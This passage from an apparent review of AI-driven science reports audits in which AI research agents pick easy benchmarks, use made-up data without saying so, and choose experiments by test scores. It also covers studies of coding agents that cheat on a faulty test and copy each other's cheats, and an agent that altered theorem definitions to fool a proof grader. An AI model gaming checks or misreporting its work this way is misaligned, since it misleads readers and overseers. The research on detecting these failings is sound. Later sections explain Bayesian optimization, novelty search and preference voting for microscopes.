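**Choice of benchmark.** Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled their order and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. When the list showed the best previous score for each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the list left the scores out. Easier datasets had higher listed scores, so the system may have picked high numbers without aiming to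 make its own method look good, though its choices would mislead readers either way. These figures cover only the third or so of its research plans that named any benchmarks.

To check whether the systems trained on leaked test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that has learned the rule perfectly will then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something is wrong. They ran each system 20 times and found no case of training on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.48% in another. In these runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up a dataset, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs without disclosing it, though its scores of 66% and 71% were unremarkable.

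**Choice of metric.** The systems received two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The researchers then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which that measure was lower. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was higher in those runs, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

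Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both decide which experiment to develop or report using an internal reward that takes test results into account. Researchers collected sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Over 200 trials, Agent Laboratory chose that candidate 43.5% of the time after the reversal, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 chose it 31.5% of the time, down from 82.0%, and chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49.0% of the time, up from zero.

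This is the clearest of the four failings, because the only thing that changed was a number that should not have affected the choice. The experiment does not measure how much the habit inflates published results, which depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 10,000 test examples, reporting the best of the five overstates accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on average. On 100 examples, the overstatement can average nearly 5 points. It also grows with the number of methods tried, and an automated system can try a great many.

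Luo and colleagues next tested whether a reviewer could spot the failings. For each failing, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that failing, and asked a language model to judge each project, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Failing | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
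| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the detector did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Given the logs and code as well, it caught 78% of affected projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. The researchers recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated work. The case for this is strong, but the detector is not yet good enough to reject papers by itself. If one paper in ten had a given failing, only about 22% of the flagged papers would have it. The researchers also had to insert some failings by hand, including leaked test data, and real ones may be harder to find.

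### How often agents cheat, and how it spreads

The systems in that audit used models from 2025 or earlier. Vaid (2026) tested newer models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (one per working session). The agents received programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer. A correct program must fail that test, so passing it is a sign of cheating, as 100% accuracy was in the audit with flipped labels. The agents' instructions were not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

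Small changes in the instructions alter these models' cheating rates so much that no single rate describes them. Of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When Vaid added one sentence saying that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on agents that Google DeepMind had set to work on mathematical problems.

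Vaid's main subject was what happens when agents see each other's work. In the first team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison exaggerates the effect if some problems tempt agents more than others, because teams working on those problems would have more cheats on display and more agents ready to cheat anyway. Later experiments avoided this by planting the cheats in the shared record:

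| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold in other settings, because in work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

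An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works and suggests that it is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the record's description of it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Apparent permission therefore increased copying, but most agents copied the method even without it.

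In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat cheated. Vaid takes this as evidence that rejection offers little protection. This evidence is weaker than the audit result, because 33% of agents in the first team experiment cheated before the record contained anything to copy.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem, where the record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% versus 32%.

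Vaid then placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so only the first provides evidence that cheating spreads through a large network. The timing of warnings also mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

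A flawed evaluator can do more damage in a group of agents than to a single agent, because its "accepted" label goes into a record that others rely on, as the A-Lab's doubtful identification of KMn₃O₆ did. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. It is less clear how strongly cheating spreads outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested, but points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the message board involved unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

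### What a proof checker can guarantee

One response to these problems is to use evaluators that can't be fooled. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that a reliable verifier gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but only in fields that have one. The best example is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the target is a proof of a particular statement, passing the check is the same as reaching the target, even if the proof is ugly or no person understands it. An agent optimizing to pass the check therefore has very little to exploit.

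Georgiev and colleagues used Lean in this way for one result about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a small Kakeya set in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points, a second AI system proved a formula for its size, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

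A proof checker verifies that a proof is valid, but not that the statement being proved is the one the user intended. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone enters the theorem into a proof checker but leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes the statement they entered. The checker will correctly accept this refutation, even though it doesn't apply to Fermat's theorem.

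An agent can also create such a mismatch itself. In the DeepMind case, The Next Web reports, one agent discovered that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols without changing the theorem's text. This turned an unproved conjecture into a trivial truth, and the grading software accepted it because the text was unchanged and the proof was valid. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. The agents soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The flaw was in the software around Lean, and a grader that prevented agents from changing either the statement or its definitions would have blocked this trick.

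People still have to decide whether the statement is the one they care about. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". The same limit applies to software. A formal proof that a kernel gives the right output for every possible input would rule out the memory exploit. But the kernel that always returned 1.0 would still pass, because 1.0 is the correct answer to the task as written.

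## Microscopes that model the whole spectrum and search for novelty

People still have to decide what a reliable evaluator should measure, and laboratories often have to decide before they know what the data will look like. Researchers have tried two ways to make a search depend less on that decision. In one, the program learns to predict the full output of an experiment and computes the score afterwards. In the other, the program has no fixed goal and looks for results unlike those it has already recorded.

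### Predicting the output before scoring it

Standard Bayesian optimization fits its model to the scores. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions*, proposed fitting it to the outputs instead. They write the score as

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x stands for the experiment's settings, h(x) is its output, which may be a long list of numbers, and g is the formula that turns the output into a score. Finding h(x) requires a slow experiment, while computing g takes almost no time. In a laboratory, h(x) could be a spectrum and g the scalarizer.

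Suppose a laboratory wants a film that emits light at 520 nanometres and scores each film by the square of its distance from that target, so lower is better. A film with 10% of some additive emits at 500 nanometres and scores 400. A film with 30% also scores 400, so it could have emitted at either 500 or 540. If it emitted at 540, the wavelength probably passes through 520 somewhere between 10% and 30% additive, but if it emitted at 500, there is no sign of that. A standard program receives only the scores, so it proposes the same next experiment in both cases.

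A model of the wavelength can use this difference. Say that for 20% additive it predicts the average of the two readings, with a standard deviation of 10 nanometres, and for 35% it predicts the second reading again, with a standard deviation of 20. The expected improvements in the score are then:

| Second film emitted at | Testing 20% | Testing 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 540 nanometres | 308 | 128 |
| 500 nanometres | 110 | 128 |

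The program tests 20% in the first case and 35% in the second.

To calculate such figures in general, the program draws many plausible outputs for each untested setting, applies g to each draw, and averages the improvement on the best score so far. It needs this simulation because the scores usually don't follow a normal distribution even when the outputs do; a squared miss, for example, can't be negative.

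Astudillo and Frazier ran each of their computer tests 100 times. In one problem, with four settings and five outputs, the aim was to match a target set of outputs. After 50 evaluations, their method's shortfall from the best possible score was about 100,000 times smaller than that of the best standard method. In a second problem, with three settings and four outputs, it was about 100 times smaller. Their method needed about 30 evaluations in the first problem and 10 in the second to match what the best standard method achieved in 100. In the second problem, choosing settings at random also worked surprisingly well if the program modelled the outputs, which means that much of the gain came from the extra information rather than from choosing better experiments.

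These tests had no measurement noise, and the largest had only 12 outputs, whereas a spectrum can have a thousand or more. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs if the program models each one separately, and with the square of that number if it also models how they vary together. Separate models don't capture how neighbouring points in a spectrum tend to rise and fall together. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on such methods, describes a later extension to networks of functions, in which the output of one stage becomes the input of the next.

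Because the model predicts outputs, people can change g without making new measurements. If the laboratory decides it wants 540 nanometres instead, the program can rescore every tested and untested setting at once. The predictions will be most accurate where the program searched under the old goal, so the new goal may still require more data. The method also still optimizes g, so if g is a poor guide to the target, better predictions of the spectrum will help the program find the wrong film sooner.

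### Searching without a goal

Novelty search comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the ones that score best. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual score was how close the robot finished to the goal. In the harder of their two mazes, dead ends lay near the goal and the correct route first led away from it, so rewarding closeness drew the search into the dead ends.

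They rewarded robots instead for finishing where few others had finished. The novelty of a robot's behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier novel ones. In the maze, a behaviour was simply the robot's final position.

Rewarding closeness solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, which was no better than selecting robots at random (4 of 40). Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40, after about 35,000 trials on average.

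Two variations show how much this success depended on the set-up. In the first, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so robots could wander off into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the second, they kept the walls but measured novelty by the closeness score, so robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal. That version succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. A scalarizer can therefore hide useful differences from a novelty search as well as from an optimizer.

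Few laboratories can afford 35,000 trials. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024), in *BEACON*, reduced the number to a few hundred or fewer by combining novelty search with Gaussian processes. Their program works as follows:

1. It fits a model of how the outcomes depend on the settings.
2. It draws one plausible version of that whole relationship at random, a technique called *Thompson sampling*.
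3. For each candidate, it takes the outcome in that draw and averages its distance from the k nearest outcomes found so far. It uses the model's smoothed estimates of past outcomes instead of the raw readings, to reduce the effect of noise.
4. It tests the candidate with the largest average distance.

The random draw balances novelty against uncertainty. Suppose k is 1 and the outcomes so far are 1, 2 and 9. Candidate P has a predicted outcome of 5 with almost no uncertainty, so its novelty is about 3. Candidate Q has a predicted outcome of 2, which has zero novelty, but its standard deviation is 4. In about 23% of draws, Q's drawn outcome is more than 3 away from every earlier outcome, and the program tests Q. Otherwise it tests P.

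Tang and colleagues measured success by *reachability*, the share of preset ranges of outcomes in which the search found at least one example. In a database of 98,000 porous crystals, their program found examples in all 25 ranges of hydrogen storage capacity. In an artificial problem with two outcomes, it reached nearly 80% of the ranges, while the other methods stayed below about 40%. It was also the only method to solve a simulated maze in all 20 repeats. Expected improvement, a method rewarded for getting closer to the goal, did not solve the maze every time.

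### Three microscope studies

Three recent studies used novelty to steer microscopes: *Beyond Optimization* (Bulanadi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues, 2026) and *PATHFINDER* (Barakati, Slautin and colleagues, 2026). The last two come from one group at the University of Tennessee. Each study tested its method on stored data before running it on a live instrument. The methods differ in what they compare to decide whether something is novel, as the table of live runs shows.

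| Study | Sample | Raw data | Novelty compares | Measurements per run | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulanadi and colleagues | Ferroelectric film | Hysteresis loops | Whole loops | 100 | Search for large loop area |
| Pratiush and colleagues | Mixed nanoparticles | X-ray spectra | Strength of the selenium signal | 100 | Expected improvement; highest uncertainty |
| Barakati and colleagues | Lead titanate film | Force spectroscopy | Patches of the initial image | 60 | Another definition of novelty |

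Only Bulanadi and colleagues compared whole raw observations. Their stored data were 10,000 hysteresis loops from a lead titanate film, and each search ran for 200 steps. The baseline search targeted loops with a large area and found many of the largest, but it took nearly all its measurements inside domains polarized perpendicular to the surface, near the domain walls.

This made it worse at predicting loop area across the film, although the fixed metric did help it find large loops. After 10 random measurements, its average error was 0.24. The error fell to 0.18 over the next 80 steps, then rose to 0.30 by the end. Its final map showed large loops near the walls in all the perpendicular domains, but the loops were actually larger in one of these domains than in another. Two searches for novel loops, which used different novelty scores, brought the error down to 0.15 and 0.16, even though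 neither was designed to predict loop area.

Bulanadi and colleagues also tried a version that measures around one novel spot and jumps to a more distant region at every fifth measurement. Its error rose at first, to 0.29 with one novelty score and 0.39 with the other, and ended at 0.16 with both. On these data, the jumps brought no clear benefit by the end.

On the live microscope, the baseline took almost no measurements in a large domain polarized parallel to the surface. The novelty searches spent more time there and collected more varied loops. Measuring a loop can permanently alter the film, so each search had to use a different area, and differences between the areas may explain some of the results. Repeating the comparison in four places reduces that concern. The searches recorded kinds of loops that the baseline neglected, but the study does not identify a new physical phenomenon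 among them.

Some of the gains that Pratiush and colleagues report are in the variety of places measured. On stored loops from lead titanate, both baselines soon concentrated on a small part of the film, while their version of BEACON kept moving around the film. BEACON also covered the range of loop areas sooner, but the baselines reached similar coverage by the end of the 300 steps. On stored electron energy-loss spectra from nanoparticles, all three methods covered the range of scores about equally well, but BEACON visited a clearly wider variety of local structures. In the live run, on a mixture of nanorods, nanoplatelets and quantum dots, it also visited a wider variety of image patches. BEACON added about 0.03 seconds of computing to each step, compared with about 3 seconds for the measurement.

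Their program uses deep kernel learning to predict a single score for each patch and measures novelty as the distance between scores, so two loops with the same area but different shapes count as the same. Pratiush and colleagues chose this because the novelty of whole spectra would depend on how one measures the distance between them, and they claim only that their method "partially alleviates" the problem of choosing a scalarizer. Their formula, as written, also compares each candidate only with the top-scoring fraction of earlier results, so a weak response could keep counting as novel however often the microscope had recorded it.

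PATHFINDER looks for novelty in the image instead of the spectrum. A neural network compresses each image patch to two numbers, and a patch counts as novel if its numbers are far from those of other patches. The program's other goal is a fixed score computed from the spectroscopic data. It keeps the two goals separate and favours measurements that should extend the set of best trade-offs between them.

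It measures that extension as an area on a graph of novelty against score. Suppose the best measurements so far are (2, 8) and (8, 2), where the first number is novelty and the second is score. Together they cover an area of 28, which contains every point that at least one of them equals or beats on both goals. A new measurement at (5, 5) would add 9 to this area. One at (2, 9) would add only 2, although its score would be the highest yet.

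Barakati and colleagues tested this on 7,755 image patches from stored data on indium oxide nanoparticles, then on a live lead titanate film, with 10 random measurements followed by 50 that the program chose. On the film, unusual structures clustered near domain boundaries and only partly overlapped with the places where the model predicted a strong response. A search for strong responses alone would probably have missed some of them, but the main experiments did not include such a search. The researchers also compared two definitions of novelty, one relative to the whole image and fixed at the start, the other relative to the places already measured. The second led to a wider variety of structures, as expected, because it directly rewards moving away from earlier measurements.

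### Novelty is also a proxy

A novelty score reduces an observation to one number, and the search selects for high scores. People who use it to look for new physics or a useful material are therefore still optimizing a proxy. Lehman and Stanley call novelty "a proxy for stepping stones", meaning the intermediate discoveries that lead to a solution. Tang and colleagues call their distance score a proxy for reachability. In an illustration with one setting and one outcome, the score's rank correlation with the probability of reaching a new range was 0.77.

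The result also depends on how people define distance. Bulanadi and colleagues applied five novelty scores to the same 10,000 loops. The domain walls were the least novel places on the film when scored by distance from the average loop, but the only novel places when scored by how isolated each loop was from its neighbours. The researchers rejected the isolation score for general exploration because it neglected the domains. They rejected two others, including distance from the average, because they gave moderate novelty to domains where the signal was weak and noisy. These decisions were sensible, but they relied on a complete map of the film and knowledge of its domains, which someone exploring an unknown sample would not have.

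Noise is a particular problem for distances between whole spectra. Suppose a spectrum has 1,000 readings, each with random noise of standard deviation 1, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Two measurements of the same spectrum are typically about 45 apart. A new peak that raises ten neighbouring readings by 5 each would be obvious on a plot, but it increases the distance only to about 47. A spectrum with no new feature but 20% more noise is about 49 from the original, so it would look more novel than the one with the peak.

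Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, warn of the same problem in a related method. Their score is high where spectra change quickly as the settings change, because scientists at a synchrotron told them that those regions should get the most measurements. In simulated experiments on mixtures of crystal phases, searches guided by this score reconstructed the mixtures with roughly a tenth of the error of an evenly spaced grid. But the score can be too high in noisy regions, especially when some regions are noisier than others.

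BEACON's smoothing helps with random noise. When Tang and colleagues replaced the smoothed estimates with raw readings, the search did worse, and the gap widened as they added noise. Smoothing can't remove an artefact that returns with every measurement, such as the effect of a speck of dust on the sample. Novelty search has an advantage over a fixed score here, because an artefact stops being novel once the archive contains enough examples of it, whereas an optimizer will keep returning to an artefact that scores well. That protection fails if the artefact keeps changing, because the search can then find new but uninformative results indefinitely, as it could in the empty space outside Lehman and Stanley's maze.

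Describing the outcome in more detail also leaves more to explore. If each measurement is divided into ten ranges, two measurements have 100 possible combinations and six have a million, far more than a few hundred experiments can cover. Lehman and Stanley found that describing a robot's path with 400 numbers, instead of its final position with two, did not significantly slow their search. But that search could use tens of thousands of trials, and the maze limited what the robots could do. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that if nearby measurements show no sign of a rare behaviour, no search guided by a Gaussian process can reliably find it in a small number of experiments. Finding it then takes broad sampling or luck.

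The most basic limitation is that novelty doesn't indicate what matters. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a search for images of all ten handwritten digits. Two 3s in different handwriting can differ greatly pixel by pixel, although a person sees the same digit. The search found all ten digits sooner when it used labels from an image classifier, standing in for a user, to exclude digits it had already found than when it relied on pixels alone. The labels helped by adding a judgement about which differences matter.

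That judgement can also come from a scientific question. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) describes a workflow that starts with the question of how the local structure of domains affects polarization switching. The software chooses where to measure, which voltages to apply and when to stop. A question like this determines which differences are relevant, but the software still has to turn it into criteria for choosing locations, and those criteria can be wrong too.

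Bulanadi and colleagues suggest starting an experiment with a novelty search, to collect varied data and build an accurate model, then switching to a fixed metric to optimize a chosen property. They found that when searching with their novelty score stopped finding new kinds of loops, the jumps to distant regions often started to help, and vice versa. They could not predict when this would happen, so they propose letting a person decide during the experiment when to switch strategies.

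## Microscopes guided by experts' pairwise votes

A person can also steer a search throughout by saying which of two results is better, as Biswas and colleagues proposed for microscopes. They blame misrepresentation for the limits of automated experiments, and also argue that early in a project many valuable results cannot yet be expressed as a metric. Researchers at that stage find promising directions by noticing unusual patterns and comparing results. An expert who has seen only ten hysteresis loops from a new film may have no basis for scoring one 7 out of 10, but can often tell which of two looks better.

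A search algorithm still needs one number per result, so the method, *proxy-modelled Bayesian optimization*, infers a utility for each result from the votes. This utility is still a scalar metric, but its scalarizer comes from the expert's votes and changes as more arrive.

### From votes to utilities

The method uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised in the 1920s to rate chess players and which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to arrive at the model, and one of the simplest starts from odds.

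Suppose an expert prefers A to B in 3 of 4 votes, or odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at the same odds, but nobody has compared A with C. The simplest consistent rule is to multiply the odds, which gives 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time.

One way to justify multiplying is to compare A and C only through B, with one vote on each pair. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, which has probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. C wins if both votes go the other way, which has probability 1/16. Any other result doesn't decide between them. A therefore wins nine times as often as C.

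Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Each outcome can therefore have a position on a line, its utility u, with the gap between two outcomes equal to the logarithm of the odds between them:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

In the example each gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, so if C has a utility of 0, B has 1.10 and A has 2.20. The gap between A and C is ln 9, for which the formula gives 90%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that adding the same constant to every utility changes none of the probabilities, so people fix the zero point by convention. An older model that uses the normal distribution instead of this formula would predict 91% for A against C, and Hamilton and his co-authors note that the two usually give very similar results.

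Software fits the model by searching for the utilities that make the recorded votes most probable. This requires few votes because there are few quantities to estimate. Sixty samples form 1,770 pairs but have only 59 independent differences in utility, so the model can predict the vote on a pair that nobody has compared.

This efficiency depends on all preferences fitting on a single scale. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a case where no set of utilities can represent the preferences. An expert who cares about two things can produce the same pattern. Suppose she prefers larger loops, but picks the cleaner one when the areas differ by only 1 unit, because she can't see that difference. Loops A, B and C have areas of 10, 9 and 8, and A is the noisiest and C the cleanest. She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each loop has one win and one loss, so the model gives all three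 the same utility, even though she had a definite preference in every pair.

### An outcome that has never lost

Suppose a new loop wins all three of its comparisons, each against a loop with a utility of 0. The model gives those three wins a probability of 39% if the new loop's utility is 1, 68% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 5. A higher utility always makes the wins more probable, so the best-fitting utility is infinite.

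*Regularization* prevents this by penalizing large utilities. A common choice is to subtract u²/2 from the logarithm of the votes' probability, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that utilities follow a standard normal distribution. The best-fitting utility after three straight wins is then about 0.88, which implies a 71% chance of winning the next comparison with a similar opponent. After 30 straight wins, the utility is about 2.43 and the chance is 92%. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) gives algorithms for fitting the model with prior assumptions of this general kind.

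Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for utilities to be finite without regularization. For every way of dividing the results into two groups, each group must contain a result that has beaten one in the other group at least once. The votes of an expert who always follows one fixed ranking never meet this condition because the top result never loses, so regularization is most necessary when the expert is most consistent.

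The search also depends on keeping utilities finite. Expected improvement compares each candidate with the best utility so far, and if that utility were enormous, no untested location would seem worth measuring. Biswas and colleagues do not specify a penalty or prior in their algorithm, although their software evidently produced finite values. The choice of penalty or prior determines how far ahead of the others an unbeaten sample appears to be.

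### The voting loop

With the settings that they used in their tests, the method works as follows:

1. The program starts with 10 samples chosen at random. For a film, each sample is a small patch of a microscope image together with the spectrum measured there.
2. An expert compares each sample with two others chosen at random, which makes 20 votes. The program fits the Bradley–Terry model to them and obtains a utility for each sample.
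3. A Gaussian process, or deep kernel learning if the inputs are image patches, predicts the utility of every place not yet measured. The program picks the place with the highest expected improvement and obtains its spectrum.
4. An AI voter compares the new sample with three earlier ones: the current best and two chosen at random. It finds the earlier sample most similar to the new one, using the structural similarity index, and votes as if the new sample had that sample's utility.
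5. After a set number of rounds, the expert looks at all the AI votes since the last check and lists the wrong ones, which the program reverses.
6. The program refits every utility to the enlarged set of votes and returns to step 3.

The AI voter consists only of the fitted Bradley–Terry model and a search for the earlier sample most like the new one. Suppose that earlier sample has a utility of 1, a randomly chosen rival has −0.5, and the current best has 2. The model predicts that the new sample would beat the rival 82% of the time and the current best 27% of the time, so the AI voter records a win over the rival and a loss to the current best.

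Limiting each round to three comparisons keeps the number of votes per round from growing as samples accumulate. The comparison with the current best is meant to catch improvements, and the random comparisons can identify samples that are good but not the best. Because the program refits everything each time, later votes can correct the effect of an early mistake.

According to Fang and colleagues, statistical analyses of the model generally assume that the choice of what to compare doesn't depend on the utilities. This scheme violates that assumption, because every round includes the current best sample and the search picks new samples for their high predicted utilities. Accuracy guarantees that rest on the assumption therefore don't carry over directly.

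### Two tests with lead titanate

Biswas and colleagues tested the method on simulated images of ferroelectric domains and on two sets of measured hysteresis loops, all based on lead titanate films. In each test they compared a version where a person cast every vote with one that used the AI voter.

| | Simulated images | Measured loops |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps after the first 10 samples | 20 | 50 |
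| Votes during the search | 60 | 150 |
| Expert checks | Every 12 AI votes | Every 15 or 30 AI votes |
| What the expert wanted | One domain wall, near the centre and fairly straight | Large loop area and little noise |
| Numerical score for comparison | The same three criteria | Loop area only |

A neural network trained on real images generated the simulated ones, and the researchers varied a single setting that moved and bent the domain wall. Both versions of the voting method found roughly the same good and bad regions as the numerical score. Their best image was slightly away from the highest-scoring one, and the researchers judged it better because its domain walls were less noisy.

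Noise was not among the three criteria. The votes may have captured something the researchers cared about but had left out of their score, which is the main reason for using votes. Or the model, with only 30 samples, may have put the peak in slightly the wrong place, and the researchers then found a reason to like the result. They judged the images themselves, knowing which method had picked each one. A simple test would have been to ask other microscopists to choose between the two images without knowing this.

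In the first set of measured loops, voting and the search for large loop area led to different parts of the film, and the loop chosen by voting was much less noisy. In the second set, they led to similar places, and the loop chosen by voting was only slightly less noisy. In both sets, using the AI voter gave much the same result as having a person cast every vote.

### A fairer baseline

The voters were looking for large, clean loops, while the numerical score rewarded large ones whether or not they were clean. It is not surprising that the voters found cleaner loops. Both halves of their preference could have gone into a formula. Loop area already had one, which Liu and colleagues list among the scalarizers used in earlier automated microscopy, and noise is measurable as the scatter among the recorded loops. A competing score might have been

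score = area − λ × noise

where λ sets how much area the expert would give up for a cleaner loop. Biswas and colleagues did not test a score of this kind, so their results don't show that votes captured anything a formula could not.

Votes might still be the easier way to settle λ. Suppose one loop has an area of 10 and a noise level of 4, and another has an area of 8 and a noise level of 1. The formula favours the first if λ is below 2/3 and the second if it is above. Few people could name the right λ in advance, but an expert who votes for the second loop has indicated that λ is above 2/3, and further votes would narrow the range. On this reading, the experiments support the more modest claim that an expert can convey a trade-off through comparisons without having to write it down.

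The case for votes would be stronger if the expert responded to a feature nobody had listed beforehand, such as an unexpected kink in the loop. The published tests used criteria fixed at the start and don't include an example of this.

### How many votes the AI voter saves

For the measured loops, the researchers recorded how often the expert reversed an AI vote. The rate was highest early on and soon fell below 10–20% in most runs, with occasional sharp rises. Each run averaged between 16% and 25%. They conclude that the AI voter was right at least 75% of the time and therefore cut human voting by at least 75%.

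The second figure doesn't follow from the first. At each check, the expert has to look at every AI vote since the previous check to find the mistakes. At a correction rate of 16–25%, the expert enters about 24 to 38 changes over 150 votes but still examines all 150 comparisons. An expert shown the AI's answer may also accept it in close cases, which would make the AI voter look more accurate than it is.

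The arrangement reduces interruptions. The search stops 50 times when a person casts every vote, 10 times with checks every 15 votes, and 5 times with checks every 30 votes. That could matter a great deal on a live instrument, where an expert who had to approve every step would limit how fast the experiment could run.

Less frequent checks also leave errors uncorrected for longer. With a check every 30 votes, the program has 20 human votes and 30 AI votes before the expert's first review. It bases the AI votes on utilities estimated from earlier votes, but gives them the same weight as human votes when it fits the utilities again. An early error can therefore reinforce itself and influence where the program measures next, and reversing the vote later doesn't recover those measurements.

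The checks also give some protection against over-optimizing the learned utility, because the search picks samples that the model rates highly and the expert then sees their actual spectra. The checks can catch only faults visible in a spectrum.

### BOARS, an earlier voting system

The idea grew out of an earlier system called BOARS, short for Bayesian optimized active recommender system. Biswas, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system*, borrowed the approach of social media feeds, which learn from users' likes. The operator rates each spectrum as bad (0), good (1) or very good (2). The first spectrum with a positive rating becomes a template, and the operator decides how strongly each later favourite should alter it. If V is the sum of earlier ratings, v is the new rating and p is the operator's chosen weight between 0 and 1, the new template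 is

T_new = [(1 − p) V T_old + p v S] / [(1 − p) V + p v]

where S is the new spectrum. With one earlier "good", a new "very good" and p = 0.5, the template becomes one-third old and two-thirds new.

The program searches for spectra that resemble the template, with a bonus for the operator's rating. After each measurement, it asks whether the operator is satisfied with the template. Once the operator says yes, the template is final and the search continues without the operator's input.

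Averaging works well if the operator's favourite spectra are all similar. If the operator likes two quite different kinds, the average may resemble neither. Pairwise votes avoid this problem because two unlike spectra can both have high utilities. BOARS also uses the operator's input only at the beginning, which is the weakness the 2026 method was designed to address. If an unusual spectrum appears late in the search, the program scores it by its resemblance to a template the operator chose before seeing that spectrum.

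The BOARS team tested the system on two lead titanate samples after measuring all 2,500 points on a grid over each. The operator rated 10 spectra, favouring loops with a similar response to positive and negative voltages, and the program then chose 200 more points. Because every point had already been measured, the team could compare the program's predictions with each point's true resemblance to the template. On the first sample, an ordinary Gaussian process and deep kernel learning had almost the same average squared error, at 0.059 and 0.058. On the second, deep kernel learning did better, at 0.050 against 0.066. These errors show how well the program learned the template score across the film, but the test didn't check whether the operator would have liked the spectra that scored well.

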